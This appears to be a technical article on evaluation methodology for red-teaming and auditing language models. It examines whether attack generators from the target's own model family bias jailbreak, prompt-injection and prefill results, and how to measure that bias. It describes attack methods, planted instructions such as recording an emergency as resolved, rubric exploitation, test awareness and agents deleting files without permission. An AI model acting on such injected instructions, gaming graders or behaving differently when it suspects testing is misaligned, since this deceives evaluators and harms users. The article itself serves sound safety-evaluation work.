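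The testing software also gave the target a clue. When Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, reloaded saved GPT-5.2 sessions, it could add a tag of encoded data to the end of each message. The transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the target could read it, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as evidence that the messages weren't its own. On the chats, Opus 4.5's attribution rate (apparently the share of transcripts it disowned) was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On the bug fixes, the rate was slightly lower with the tags. A team comparing generators without knowing about the tags could easily conclude from the chats that Claude models are good at spotting GPT's style. The researchers recommend checking the raw requests that reach the target, since the viewer may not show everything.

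### Targets rarely object unprompted

Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public datasets and replaced one assistant message in each with text from another source, so that every target saw the same material. Fourteen models rated how likely the message was to have come from a different source than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. It would rate a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three older GPT models did worse than guessing.

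Which of six models had written the replacement made little difference. Turns by Claude models weren't much harder for Claude targets to spot than turns by GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B. This isn't good evidence against the reversed advice, because the targets hadn't written the rest of these conversations either, and a message from Claude can stand out as much as one from GPT in a conversation that neither wrote. The experiment tests whether a target notices a change of author, which is slightly different from noticing that it didn't write the text itself.

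When the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering, and the models continued about as often after a replaced message as after an original one. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned it. In one case, after earlier turns in which the assistant boasted about committing fraud, Opus 4.5 replied that it would not actually say such things. Africa, Souly and colleagues had already reported in *Prefill awareness* (2026), a forum post, that the ability to detect tampering was shallow, inconsistent and rarely spontaneous.

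Invented history doesn't seem to make targets remark on testing more often than other scenarios do, though a target may notice a test without mentioning it. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) describes how outside testers looked at whether the model would compromise safety research. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.2% of cases when it had to continue an earlier trajectory, compared with 12% when it started without one.

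### Choosing the writer

The most natural source is a real session from the target, if one exists. Its text sounds like the target and fits the question that came before it, whereas text written for the evaluation may not fit the question. The continuation audits described earlier used real sessions, but ordinary sessions seldom contain the misconduct an evaluator wants to study.

For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic found internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and cut each session off just before that point. It then had each model continue both its own sessions and the other's, because it was concerned that a model might behave differently after another model's text. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 on both sets, but the size of the difference depended heavily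 on which model had produced the sessions.

That sensitivity may not come from recognition. Each session was selected because the model that wrote it did something destructive at the next step, so each model should look worse on its own sessions, just as it would on a benchmark that kept only the questions it failed. A model that became more careful after noticing text it hadn't written would produce the same pattern. Using both sources doesn't separate the two explanations, but it does show that these two models rank in the same order with either source.

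If there is no suitable session, the next best choice is the target itself, prompted with several of its ordinary replies. However, a well-trained target may refuse to write the misconduct, or it may write a villain who sounds nothing like the target at work. A sensible fallback is a willing model from the same family, also prompted with examples of the target's replies. Nobody has shown that a model from the same family does this better than an outside model, and the large effect of five examples suggests that a team should work on the examples first. Any generator can write the user's messages and the tool results in the same transcript.

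Comparing several targets is harder, because a history can't be in every target's own voice and still be identical for all of them. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), which tests ability, has every base model continue the same opening steps. The paper takes these steps from an instruction-tuned model's session and checks that they don't give away the solution. A shared opening keeps the difficulty equal, but if Gemini writes the invented history, as in the misconduct transcripts above, the text may be closer to a Gemini target's voice than to a Claude target's.

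The shared history is probably the better choice for comparing behaviour, since rewording by other models had little consistent effect on resistance. If each target wrote its own history, one might describe a minor lapse and another a serious crime, and the content of inserted text had a much larger effect than its wording. A team that also wants the text in each target's own wording could fix the sequence of actions and have each target reword only the messages around them, but it would have to check that the rewording doesn't itself arouse suspicion.

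## How do benchmark builders choose their generators?

Benchmark builders tend to choose a generator that will write attacks without refusing or that did well in a trial. They seldom choose one because of its model family, though some deliberately use the target's own family. Only one of eight recent projects gives a reason close to self-recognition, and its generator didn't write the attacks.

### The reasons builders give

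*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) uses Mistral Large 2 as its generator. The team wanted a model that followed instructions well and had weak safety training, so that it wouldn't refuse to write harmful requests.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, by default chose an attacker from the target's model family, using Qwen3.5-9B to attack Qwen3-4B. They argue that an organisation's red team usually knows which model it is testing and can pick a matching attacker. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, used one model as target, critic and attacker because they were comparing ways of dividing up the work, and a stronger model in one role would have skewed the results.

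*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), from Uber, is the exception. It describes a filter that checks whether requests to an AI agent, and the agent's replies, fall within the agent's job. The filter is a Qwen model, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much of PAGE, the benchmark that tests it. The team wanted a filter that "never sees text authored by itself", and says that using another model family avoids "self-evaluation bias". But Claude refused to write attacks, so it supplied only ordinary and off-topic messages, and the team produced most of the attacks from templates. The precaution therefore doesn't apply to the attacks, where a red team would most want it.

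*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) checked after its experiment whether self-recognition had made the attacker try less hard against a related model's marking scheme. The attacker's task was to get a high score for a bad answer by exploiting the scheme. A Claude Opus attacker succeeded on 16 of 45 hard items when Claude Opus 5 had written the scheme, compared with 30 for schemes by Claude Sonnet 5 and 31 for schemes by DeepSeek. None of the 45 transcripts mentioned recognising the author, though the researchers note that this can't rule out an unspoken effect. Model family is a poor explanation for the gap, because schemes by GPT-5.6 models held up about as well as Opus 5's, while those by Sonnet 5, also a Claude model, did much worse.

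Other projects don't explain their choice. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Mixtral 8x22B for nearly everything and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to program the attack methods. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested models that interpret images of physical scenes, and used Qwen-Image to draw the false scenes that some attacks steer the target towards. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, used Claude Opus 4.1 throughout, after that model had done well in trials. The last row of the table comes from an example in *Running Audits*, Meridian Labs' guidance for Inspect Petri.

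| Project | What writes the material | Targets | Do families overlap? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | Mistral Large 2 | Eight GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models | No | Refuses less |
| Zhu and Yang | Qwen3.5-9B, or Gemma 3 12B in one comparison | Qwen models and Gemma 3 12B | Yes, by default | A red team can match its attacker to the target |
| Kang and colleagues | The target's own model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.7 | Always | Keeps ability constant |
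| Pal and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, templates and existing material | A Qwen filter | No | Avoids self-evaluation bias |
| Zhou and colleagues (AutoRedTeamer) | Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama, GPT, Mixtral and Claude models | Yes | None in the main text |
| Lou and colleagues | Qwen-Image, for target images | 13 models, seven of them Qwen | Yes | None in the main text |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 16 models from several developers | Yes | Not explicit, but it did well in trials |
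| Meridian Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Three GPT and three Claude models | Yes | The guidance asks for a strong auditor |

Using the same model as generator and target doesn't necessarily distort the result. AutoRedTeamer succeeded 96% of the time against Mixtral 8x7B, 82% against Llama 3.1 70B, 69% against GPT-4o and 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fixed jailbreak written by a human expert produced the same ranking, with success rates of 91%, 63%, 37% and 14%. Mixtral's high failure rate may therefore not come from using Mixtral as the generator.

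### One generator for every target

Using a single generator is inexpensive and means every target faces attacks from the same source. If the targets all come from one family, the team can pick a generator from another. A team comparing all the major families can't do this, because every strong generator belongs to a family it is testing.

Suppose four targets from different families each fail on 20% of attacks by an unrelated model, and attacks by a model from the target's own family succeed 1.4 times as often. The 1.4 figure is pessimistic because it is the highest estimate for any family in the game-referee test.

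| Who writes the attacks | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model from A's family | 28% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Models from A's, B's and C's families, a third each | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 20% |
| A model from outside all four families | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the only generator comes from model A's family, A looks the least safe of four equally safe models. If the own-family effect lowered failure rates instead, A would look the safest. Giving every target identical items doesn't correct this, because they are harder for one target than for the others.

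Anthropic confirms that the Bloom benchmark used Opus 4.1 at every stage, to generate the scenarios, simulate the user and the tools, and judge the results. The 16 target models included Anthropic's own and others from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The trials that favoured Opus 4.1 can't settle whether this was fair. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet models secret instructions to behave oddly, for example by becoming more and more peppy, and had four auditors try to draw out the behaviour. Opus 4.1 was the best at separating the altered models from normal ones. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the peppy model scored only one point apart from a normal one on a ten-point scale, compared with about six points for the other auditors. But the targets were Claude models, and Opus 4.1 had also written the scenarios and judged the transcripts. GPT-5 may have been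 bad at the task, or Claude models may respond better to a Claude auditor. The earlier Petri trial, in which GPT-5 seemed especially good at auditing Claude Sonnet models, is evidence against a general advantage for Claude auditors.

Bloom's trials also show that the choice of generator can change what a test covers. When the team asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. A target with the same slant could score differently on the two sets even if the generator's writing style had no effect on it.

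### Several generators from the tested families

Using several generators spreads an own-family effect over more targets. In the second row of the example, A, B and C look equally safe, but D, whose family supplied no generator, now looks slightly safer. CoC-Seduce has this gap because its targets came from five families and its generators from only three.

The cancellation also depends on the generators being equally strong. If the three generators' attacks succeed 30%, 20% and 10% of the time against unrelated targets, the same factor of 1.4 gives average attack success rates of 24.0% against A, 22.7% against B and 21.3% against C. A, the family of the strongest generator, is still at a disadvantage.

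Builders who use several generators also have to give each one its own prompts, checks and budget, or accept fewer items from each. This extra work is more useful if they publish results for each generator separately, which Anthropic didn't do for Petri 2.0's two auditors. Merging tests from several generators, as *SILENCER* does, is likewise less useful if the builders release only the merged score.

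### A generator outside every tested family

AutoRed avoids the problem by using Mistral Large 2 to write all the attacks and testing no Mistral models. This means the benchmark can't fairly rank Mistral's models. It also limits the builders to whichever outside model is available, which may be weaker than the models they test.

AutoRed also tried to keep the models that helped build the benchmark separate from those it tested. Mistral wrote each prompt from the point of view of a described person, to vary the prompts. AutoRed gave a first batch to six small models: two Llama, three Qwen and one DeepSeek. Each prompt's score was the number of these models that answered harmfully. AutoRed then trained a seventh model, based on Llama 3 8B, to predict the score, and used it to filter a much larger batch without running the six models each time. Low-scoring prompts went back to Mistral for revision.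 The 820 prompts with a predicted score of 6 became AutoRed-Hard, and the 6,342 with a score of 5 became AutoRed-Medium.

None of the eight models in the final test had been among the six. But six of the eight were Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek models, so the filter could still have selected attacks that work especially well on those families. A comparison with older sets of automated attacks gives some reason for concern:

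| Attack set | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 74.9% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Jailbroken | 30.5% | 8.6% | 14.4% |
| CodeChameleon | 11.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.5% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

GPT-4o was at least twice as vulnerable as either Llama model on three of the four older sets, and nearly twice as vulnerable on the fourth. This difference disappears on AutoRed-Hard, as would be expected if filtering with Llama models had made the attacks unusually effective against larger Llama models.

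The type of attack may explain this result instead. Many of the older attacks hide a harmful request inside code or a template, and the Llama models may be good at resisting such tricks. On BeaverTails, a set of plain requests written by people, the Llama models had no clear advantage either: GPT-4o failed 3.1% of the time and the two Llama models 2.9% and 6.9%. Rebuilding the set without Llama in the filter would separate the two explanations. *Jailbreak Distillation* did this with its own benchmark, and the scores hardly changed.

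AutoRed's generator comes from outside the tested model families, but its judge, Llama Guard 2, belongs to one of them.

### Attackers that learn from the target

A team can also train its own attacker instead of using an existing model unchanged. Zhu and Yang had their generator write planted instructions, ran the target on each one, and counted how many steps the target took towards the attacker's goal. They then used 16,143 pairs of better and worse attempts to train the generator to prefer instructions that had got the target further. This method makes use of attacks that nearly worked, but it requires running the target thousands of times.

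They also tested whether the generator has to match the target. Against Gemma 3 12B, the Qwen generator succeeded 29.3% of the time and a Gemma generator 23.8%, although the Gemma generator was the larger of the two. Zhu and Yang conclude that the generator's ability matters more than its family. Their results do show that an outside generator can be stronger, but not that the own-family effect is zero. The Qwen generator succeeded 41.8% of the time against the Qwen target, and nobody tried the Gemma generator on that target. Without an own-family effect, its success rate should be about

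$$41.8\%\times\frac{23.8\%}{29.3\%}\approx 34\%.$$

A much lower figure would mean that each generator did better than expected against its own family, even though another generator beat the Gemma generator on the Gemma target.

Attackers tuned on one target can succeed too often against other targets to show differences between them. *AgenticRed* (2026) developed attack systems against Llama 2 7B or Qwen3-8B, then ran them on other models without further tuning. They succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several others. This is strong evidence that these models can fail, but identical scores can't be used to rank them or detect any own-family effect.

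Kang and colleagues found that the conversation in which a model writes an attack can matter more than one might expect. After each failed attack, a critic explained what had gone wrong and an attacker wrote the next attempt. All the roles used the same underlying model, either in the target's own session or in a fresh one:

| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
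|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Fresh session | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Fresh session | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% |

The target's session was better at explaining the failure because it still had the tool results and, in some setups, its own reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered success by 6 to 17 percentage points. But asking the same session to write the next attack raised refusals from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks. One GPT-5.1 agent's success rate on direct attacks also dropped, from 85.5% to 60.6%, even though it refused only 3.6% of the time.

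A team that wants to use the target's own model should therefore have a fresh session write the attacks. These experiments don't show whether a model from another family would write better attacks, because Kang and colleagues kept the model the same on purpose.

### Attacks written or checked by people

Human-written prompts remove the own-family effect, because people don't belong to a model family. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes testing with prompts written by a team of annotators and by specialists in subjects such as security. Amazon kept updating these prompts and also used automated red teaming.

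The main drawback of having people write the attacks is the labour, and the results aren't necessarily strong. The four human-written sets that Diao and colleagues tested succeeded less than 8% of the time against every model. Those sets mostly contain straightforward requests, though, and people who can adapt to a target may do much better, as CAISI's red teamers did.

Reusing published attacks takes fewer resources than generating new ones. *SentryBench* (2026), which tests agents that handle emergency calls, combines real call transcripts with attack text from existing datasets and an instruction, such as to record the incident as resolved without sending help. A program scores the result, which avoids the bias a judge model might show towards text from a related model. But public datasets may contain model-written attacks, so builders who reuse them can't tell which generator they are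 relying on unless they know who or what wrote the text. Developers may also have trained their models on these datasets.

Templates also make the choice of generator irrelevant. Pal and colleagues filled slots in fixed sentences with different addresses, amounts and names. This method is easy to reproduce, but the attacks were easy to spot. A filter with only a general description of the agent caught 92.6% of them, compared with 57.3% of the off-topic requests. The hardest off-topic requests were ordinary messages meant for a different agent, such as a hotel booking sent to a banking assistant. Using such messages provides natural text without asking a model to write an attack, but it only tests whether an agent keeps to its job.

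An open competition can supply more variety than one team can. For *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the organisers wrote the scenarios and participants brought their own attackers and defenders, which fought 18,422 battles in the final scoring rounds. The disadvantage is that each entry combines a model with its own prompts and software, so if an attacker does badly against a defender built on a related model, the software may be the cause.

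Some builders, including CoC-Seduce's, compromise by having models write the content and people review it. Review protects against wrong labels and absurd scenarios, but it can't recover attacks that the generator never produced. Rewording the text also makes its source harder to identify, which helps realism but makes generators harder to compare.

### What Inspect Petri recommends

*Running Audits* says that choosing the right model for each role matters more than any other setting. It recommends a strong model that can reason as the auditor, and warns that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits. It recommends the strongest available model as the judge. It gives no advice on model family.

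One of its examples runs the same audit on six targets: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 is also the auditor, and Opus 4.6 is also the judge. The example is meant to show how to run several audits at once, and another example on the same page has only GPT targets. But people copy examples, and a user who copied this one would compare GPT models with Claude models in a test that Claude models both run and score.

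Meridian Labs advises users to compare runs because absolute scores are less reliable. Comparing runs removes errors that affect all six targets equally, but not errors that affect only some of them. If the auditor makes only the Claude targets look one point worse, every comparison between Claude and GPT is off by one point. The advice to discard runs in which the auditor failed is more useful here, since a failed audit can make a target look safe.

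Institutional independence doesn't solve this problem, because an independent tester can still use a generator from the target's family. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. The handover coincided with Petri 3.0, and *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) says this version lets researchers adjust the auditor and target separately. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). Both arrangements reduce a developer's control over its own results, but they don't ensure that the generator and target come from different families.

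### What counts as a different family?

Benchmark builders don't all define a model family the same way. Lou and colleagues count seven families among their 13 targets, but only six developers made those models, so they must be splitting the Qwen models into more than one family. Grouping models by descent gives fewer families, because NVIDIA made its two Cosmos-Reason models by further training Qwen models.

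A model's vulnerability to an attack may depend more on which model it was built from than on who developed it. One attack in *REDPHYS* adds a misleading instruction to the question about an image. Under this attack, Qwen3-VL-8B and the two Cosmos-Reason models answered incorrectly 75% to 77% of the time, while no other model exceeded 66%. Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same developer as Qwen3-VL-8B and is about the same size, was wrong 64% of the time. However, the three most vulnerable models were also the least accurate without any attack, so a shared weakness inherited from Qwen is only one possible explanation.

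Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes it even harder to tell which models are related. A student from a different developer, with a different design, can still pick up enough of the teacher's traits that the teacher favours it when acting as a judge, as in *Preference Leakage*. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was distilled from another, since developers rarely disclose all their training data. GLM-4.5's tendency to call itself Claude suggests distillation, but a model could also learn this from ordinary web pages that quote Claude.

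Even models with no such connection can write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The study found similar convergence on many other open-ended requests. Replacing a Claude generator with a GPT one may therefore add fewer new attack ideas than the change of developer suggests. The two models' styles may still differ, though, so a target might be able to tell them apart by their wording.

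Which models count as relatives of the target depends on what the team is worried about. If the worry is that the target will recognise its own writing, only the exact same model may count, since even another version from the same developer may be different enough. If the worry is shared blind spots, training data matters more, and models from two different developers may count as relatives. For attacks tuned on a particular model, the relatives that matter are the models descended from it, whoever released them. Readers can apply whichever definition they need if a benchmark names the exact generator, the models used to filter or tune its attacks, and any known teacher or parent models.

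## How can a team measure the effect of its own choice?

A team can measure the own-family effect by having generators from two families write attacks for the same scenarios, then trying every attack on targets from both families. This is easy to set up, but detecting a small effect takes thousands of runs.

### A crossed test

Suppose the team has a GPT model and a Claude model available as generators, and wants to test planted emails.

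1. People write the scenarios, or take them from real cases. Each scenario fixes the user's task, the instruction the attacker wants the target to follow, and the facts the email can mention.
2. Both generators write an email for every scenario from the same brief, without access to any target.
3. The team adds one neutral email per scenario, which gives the instruction plainly and makes no attempt to persuade.
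4. People write attacks for the same scenarios.
5. The team runs every email on two GPT targets and two Claude targets with the same settings, and where possible uses a program to check whether the target followed the instruction.

Fixing the scenarios first avoids the differences in difficulty that complicated the CoC-Seduce results. The neutral emails show how often targets fail without persuasion. The human-written attacks show how vulnerable each target is to text from outside any model family.

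The team should also ask one generator for two batches of emails and analyse them as if they came from different generators. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model. Because the batches don't really differ, an analysis that repeatedly finds a difference is flawed.

### A model with an own-family term

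The simple ratio method used earlier for CoC-Seduce gives no margin of error and ignores differences between scenarios. A regression can handle both:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + s_g + v_t + \phi F_{gt} + u_i$$

- $p$ is the probability that the target fails, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, the same logit as in the capability curves.
- $\mu$ is the baseline, the log-odds for one reference generator and one reference target on an average scenario, before any own-family effect.
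- $s_g$ is how much stronger generator $g$ is than the reference generator.
- $v_t$ is how much more vulnerable target $t$ is than the reference target.
- $F_{gt}$ is 1 if the generator and target share a family and 0 otherwise, so $\phi$ is the own-family effect. It multiplies the odds of failure by $e^\phi$.
- $u_i$ is the difficulty of scenario $i$. It is a *random effect*, which means the model treats the scenarios as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much difficulty varies across it.

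*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies regressions of this type to AI benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency that published it, says in its summary, *New Report*, that these regressions often give more precise results than simple averages but rely on more assumptions. They also estimate each question's difficulty, which can help a team find ambiguous or broken scenarios. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes short code for fitting a similar model in R, a free statistics program.

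The team can add a term for pairs in which the generator and target are exactly the same model. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did this for judges, and switched off the family term whenever a judge rated its own answers. Without such a term, the team could mistake an effect of self-recognition for a weaker effect of the whole family.

### Why one generator isn't enough

Suppose generator A succeeds 20% of the time against target A, from its own family, and 10% against target B. Target A may be more vulnerable to everyone, or only to its own family. The results from generator A are the same either way, so the team needs generator B to tell the explanations apart:

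| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 20% | 10% |
| Generator B, if target A is more vulnerable to everyone | 20% | 10% |
| Generator B, if each target is more vulnerable to its own family | 10% | 20% |
| Generator B, if it is weaker and both explanations are partly true | 8% | 6% |

(The second and third rows assume that the two generators are equally strong.)

In the last case, the own-family term is half the difference between the two same-family log-odds and the two cross-family ones:

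$$\phi = \tfrac12\left[\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.80}+\ln\tfrac{0.06}{0.94}-\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.90}-\ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.92}\right]\approx 0.25.$$

Sharing a family therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.3. Target A's greater general vulnerability multiplies them by about 1.75.

This $\phi$ is an average over the two families. If GPT models were easier to fool with GPT text and Claude models were harder to fool with Claude text, the two effects could cancel. The human-written attacks give a separate estimate of how much more vulnerable target A is than target B. If the gap is larger with generator A's attacks, the excess is an estimate of the effect for A's family alone. The human writers should write new attacks, since developers may have trained their models on published ones.

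Two generators and two targets give four failure rates, and the model estimates four numbers from them, so it always fits perfectly and the team can't tell whether it is wrong. With two targets from each family, there are eight rates and six numbers, which leaves some room to check the model. The team can add a separate term for every generator-target pair and see whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) made a similar check on ways of combining several model calls. On chess puzzles, the choice of method made no significant difference on average (p = 0.23), but its effect differed significantly between models (p = 0.002). If generators and targets interact this much for reasons unrelated to family, a positive $\phi$ may reflect which models the team happened to choose.

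### How many runs it takes

Suppose targets fail on 10% of attacks from other families and 12% from their own. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With one run per attack and independent groups, the sample-size formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.12\times0.88)}{(0.12-0.10)^2}\approx 3{,}840.$$

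The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The team needs 3,840 same-family runs and 3,840 cross-family runs, or 1,920 for each pair in a two-by-two test. Larger effects need far fewer:

| Cross-family failure rate | Same-family failure rate | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |
| 10% | 14% | about 1,030 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |

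If cross-family attacks succeed 10% of the time, a team with 20 runs per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if same-family attacks succeed at least about 46% of the time. Slater and colleagues had 20 runs per pair, though their ten-point scores carry more information than a yes or no. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) had Gemini and GPT-4 attack themselves and each other, with 160 same-model attacks and 160 cross-model attacks. With the same 10% baseline, a test of that size can reliably detect a same-model rate of about 21% or more.

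A small test that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. If every pair has a true failure rate of 10%, a typical 95% interval for the own-family factor $e^\phi$ runs from about 0.86 to 1.16 with 1,920 runs per pair, but from about 0.2 to 4 with 20 runs. The team should decide before the test which values are too close to 1 to matter, and conclude that the effect is negligible only if the whole interval falls within that range.

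The figure of 3,840 also assumes that the items are independent. If each scenario appears in $m$ versions within the same group, the team must multiply the number of runs by roughly

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between scenarios. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias models' judgements, that share was 6.6%. With four versions per scenario, as in CoC-Seduce, the team would then need about 4,600 runs per group. If $\rho$ were 50%, it would need 9,600. On three real benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large, and a threefold increase means that a team needs nine times as many items for the same precision.

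Using the same scenarios in both groups reduces the number of runs needed, because a difficult scenario then affects both rates. If same-family and cross-family results on the same scenarios have a correlation of 0.3, the requirement falls from 3,840 to about 2,700 pairs of runs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, can simulate such cases.

Running each email several times helps less than adding scenarios. In Miller's example, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. A model's temperature controls how random its answers are. Setting it to zero is a poor substitute for repeats because it changes the behaviour under test and, in another of Miller's examples, triples the part of the variance that repeats can't remove.

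### Variation between whole runs

Adaptive audits need more repetition, because one early success or failure can affect everything that follows. In *ACEA*, one attacker faced the same defence and target, GPT-4o, in three runs of 30 rounds each, and its success rates were 20%, 0% and 20%. If the rounds were independent and each had the average 13.3% chance of success, a 30-round run would have no successes only about 1.4% of the time.

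The rounds probably weren't independent, because the attacker received hints based on earlier rounds and its memory of strategies built up until the researchers reset it. Ninety rounds in three runs therefore provide less information than 90 separate attacks. A team using an auditor should repeat whole audits and include a random effect for each audit in its statistical model.

Differences between targets were much larger. With the same attacker and defence, the success rate was 0.000 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.700 against Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. Each figure comes from one run, but the variation seen with GPT-4o can't easily explain a gap of 70 percentage points. Giving GPT-4o more permissive instructions made little difference. The success rate was 0.100, compared with an average of 0.133 before.

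The team can learn almost nothing about the own-family effect from a target that never fails or always fails. A short pilot can identify scenarios on which each target fails some of the time, as long as the team chooses them using neutral or human-written emails. Choosing them by one generator's successes would bring back the filtering bias.

### Having a third model rewrite the attacks

If the crossed test finds an own-family effect, the team can check whether it depends on wording. A model from a third family rewrites all the attacks while keeping their facts and arguments, and the team repeats the test. If targets respond to their own family's style, the effect should shrink.

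Rewriting also changes how strong an attack is, so the team should compare $\phi$ before and after rewriting instead of comparing raw success rates. Suppose that after rewriting, generator A's success rate falls from 20% to 14% against target A and from 10% to 7% against target B. The drop against target A is then more likely to come from weaker attacks than from target A no longer recognising the style. An effect of style would be more plausible if the rate against target B had stayed at 10%.

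Even a clear fall in $\phi$ wouldn't prove that the target recognized the author, because a target may find its own family's phrasing persuasive without identifying who wrote it. If $\phi$ stays the same, the cause is more likely the content, such as knowledge that the generator and target share.

The rewritten text also has a new style, and rewriting can leave traces that a target model detects, as Claude models did when reading rewritten text in their own turns. By rewriting the human-written attacks as well, the team can measure how much of the change is unrelated to the original generator. The rewriter should aim for a fixed length, since length alone can reveal the generator, as it often did in CoC-Seduce. The team can then train a small classifier to identify the original generator from the rewritten text. If the classifier succeeds, the rewriting hasn't removed the differences between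 generators.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge the choice of generator only if the team publishes enough detail:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings of the generator, target and judge | Two models from one family can differ greatly in strength |
| Prompts given to the generator, and who wrote the scenarios | Prompts affect strength, and scenarios affect difficulty |
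| Refusals by each generator and target, by subject | Missing items can change which target looks safer |
| Models that filtered, tuned or rewrote the attacks | They can bias the test even if they wrote none of it |
| Results for every generator-target pair, with the number of scenarios and runs | An overall average hides any own-family effect |
| The judge's error rates for each target and generator | A difference in errors can look like a difference in safety |

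Some published work provides parts of this. Chen and colleagues break down refusals by model. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tests how models persuade, deceive and coerce one another, reports the sample size, standard error and confidence interval for individual pairs of models.

The last row of the table matters even when the same judge scores every target. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a safe behaviour particular to Claude 2.1 that two judges often mistook for harmful compliance. They also warn that gibberish attacks may produce confused replies that judges wrongly count as successes. A generator that writes strange text could seem stronger for the same reason.

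Official guidance doesn't yet fill this gap. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, excludes red teaming and building new evaluations from its scope. It does advise recording each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would also suit a team that revises its generator's prompts.

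Missing records are hard to replace. The platform in *ACEA* didn't save which model served as the target, so the researchers had to work it out by matching the times of model requests to those of the runs. They had only one matching run each for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, and they don't name the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the saved data wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse. A team can avoid these problems by saving every attack, reply and verdict, along with the exact models that produced them.
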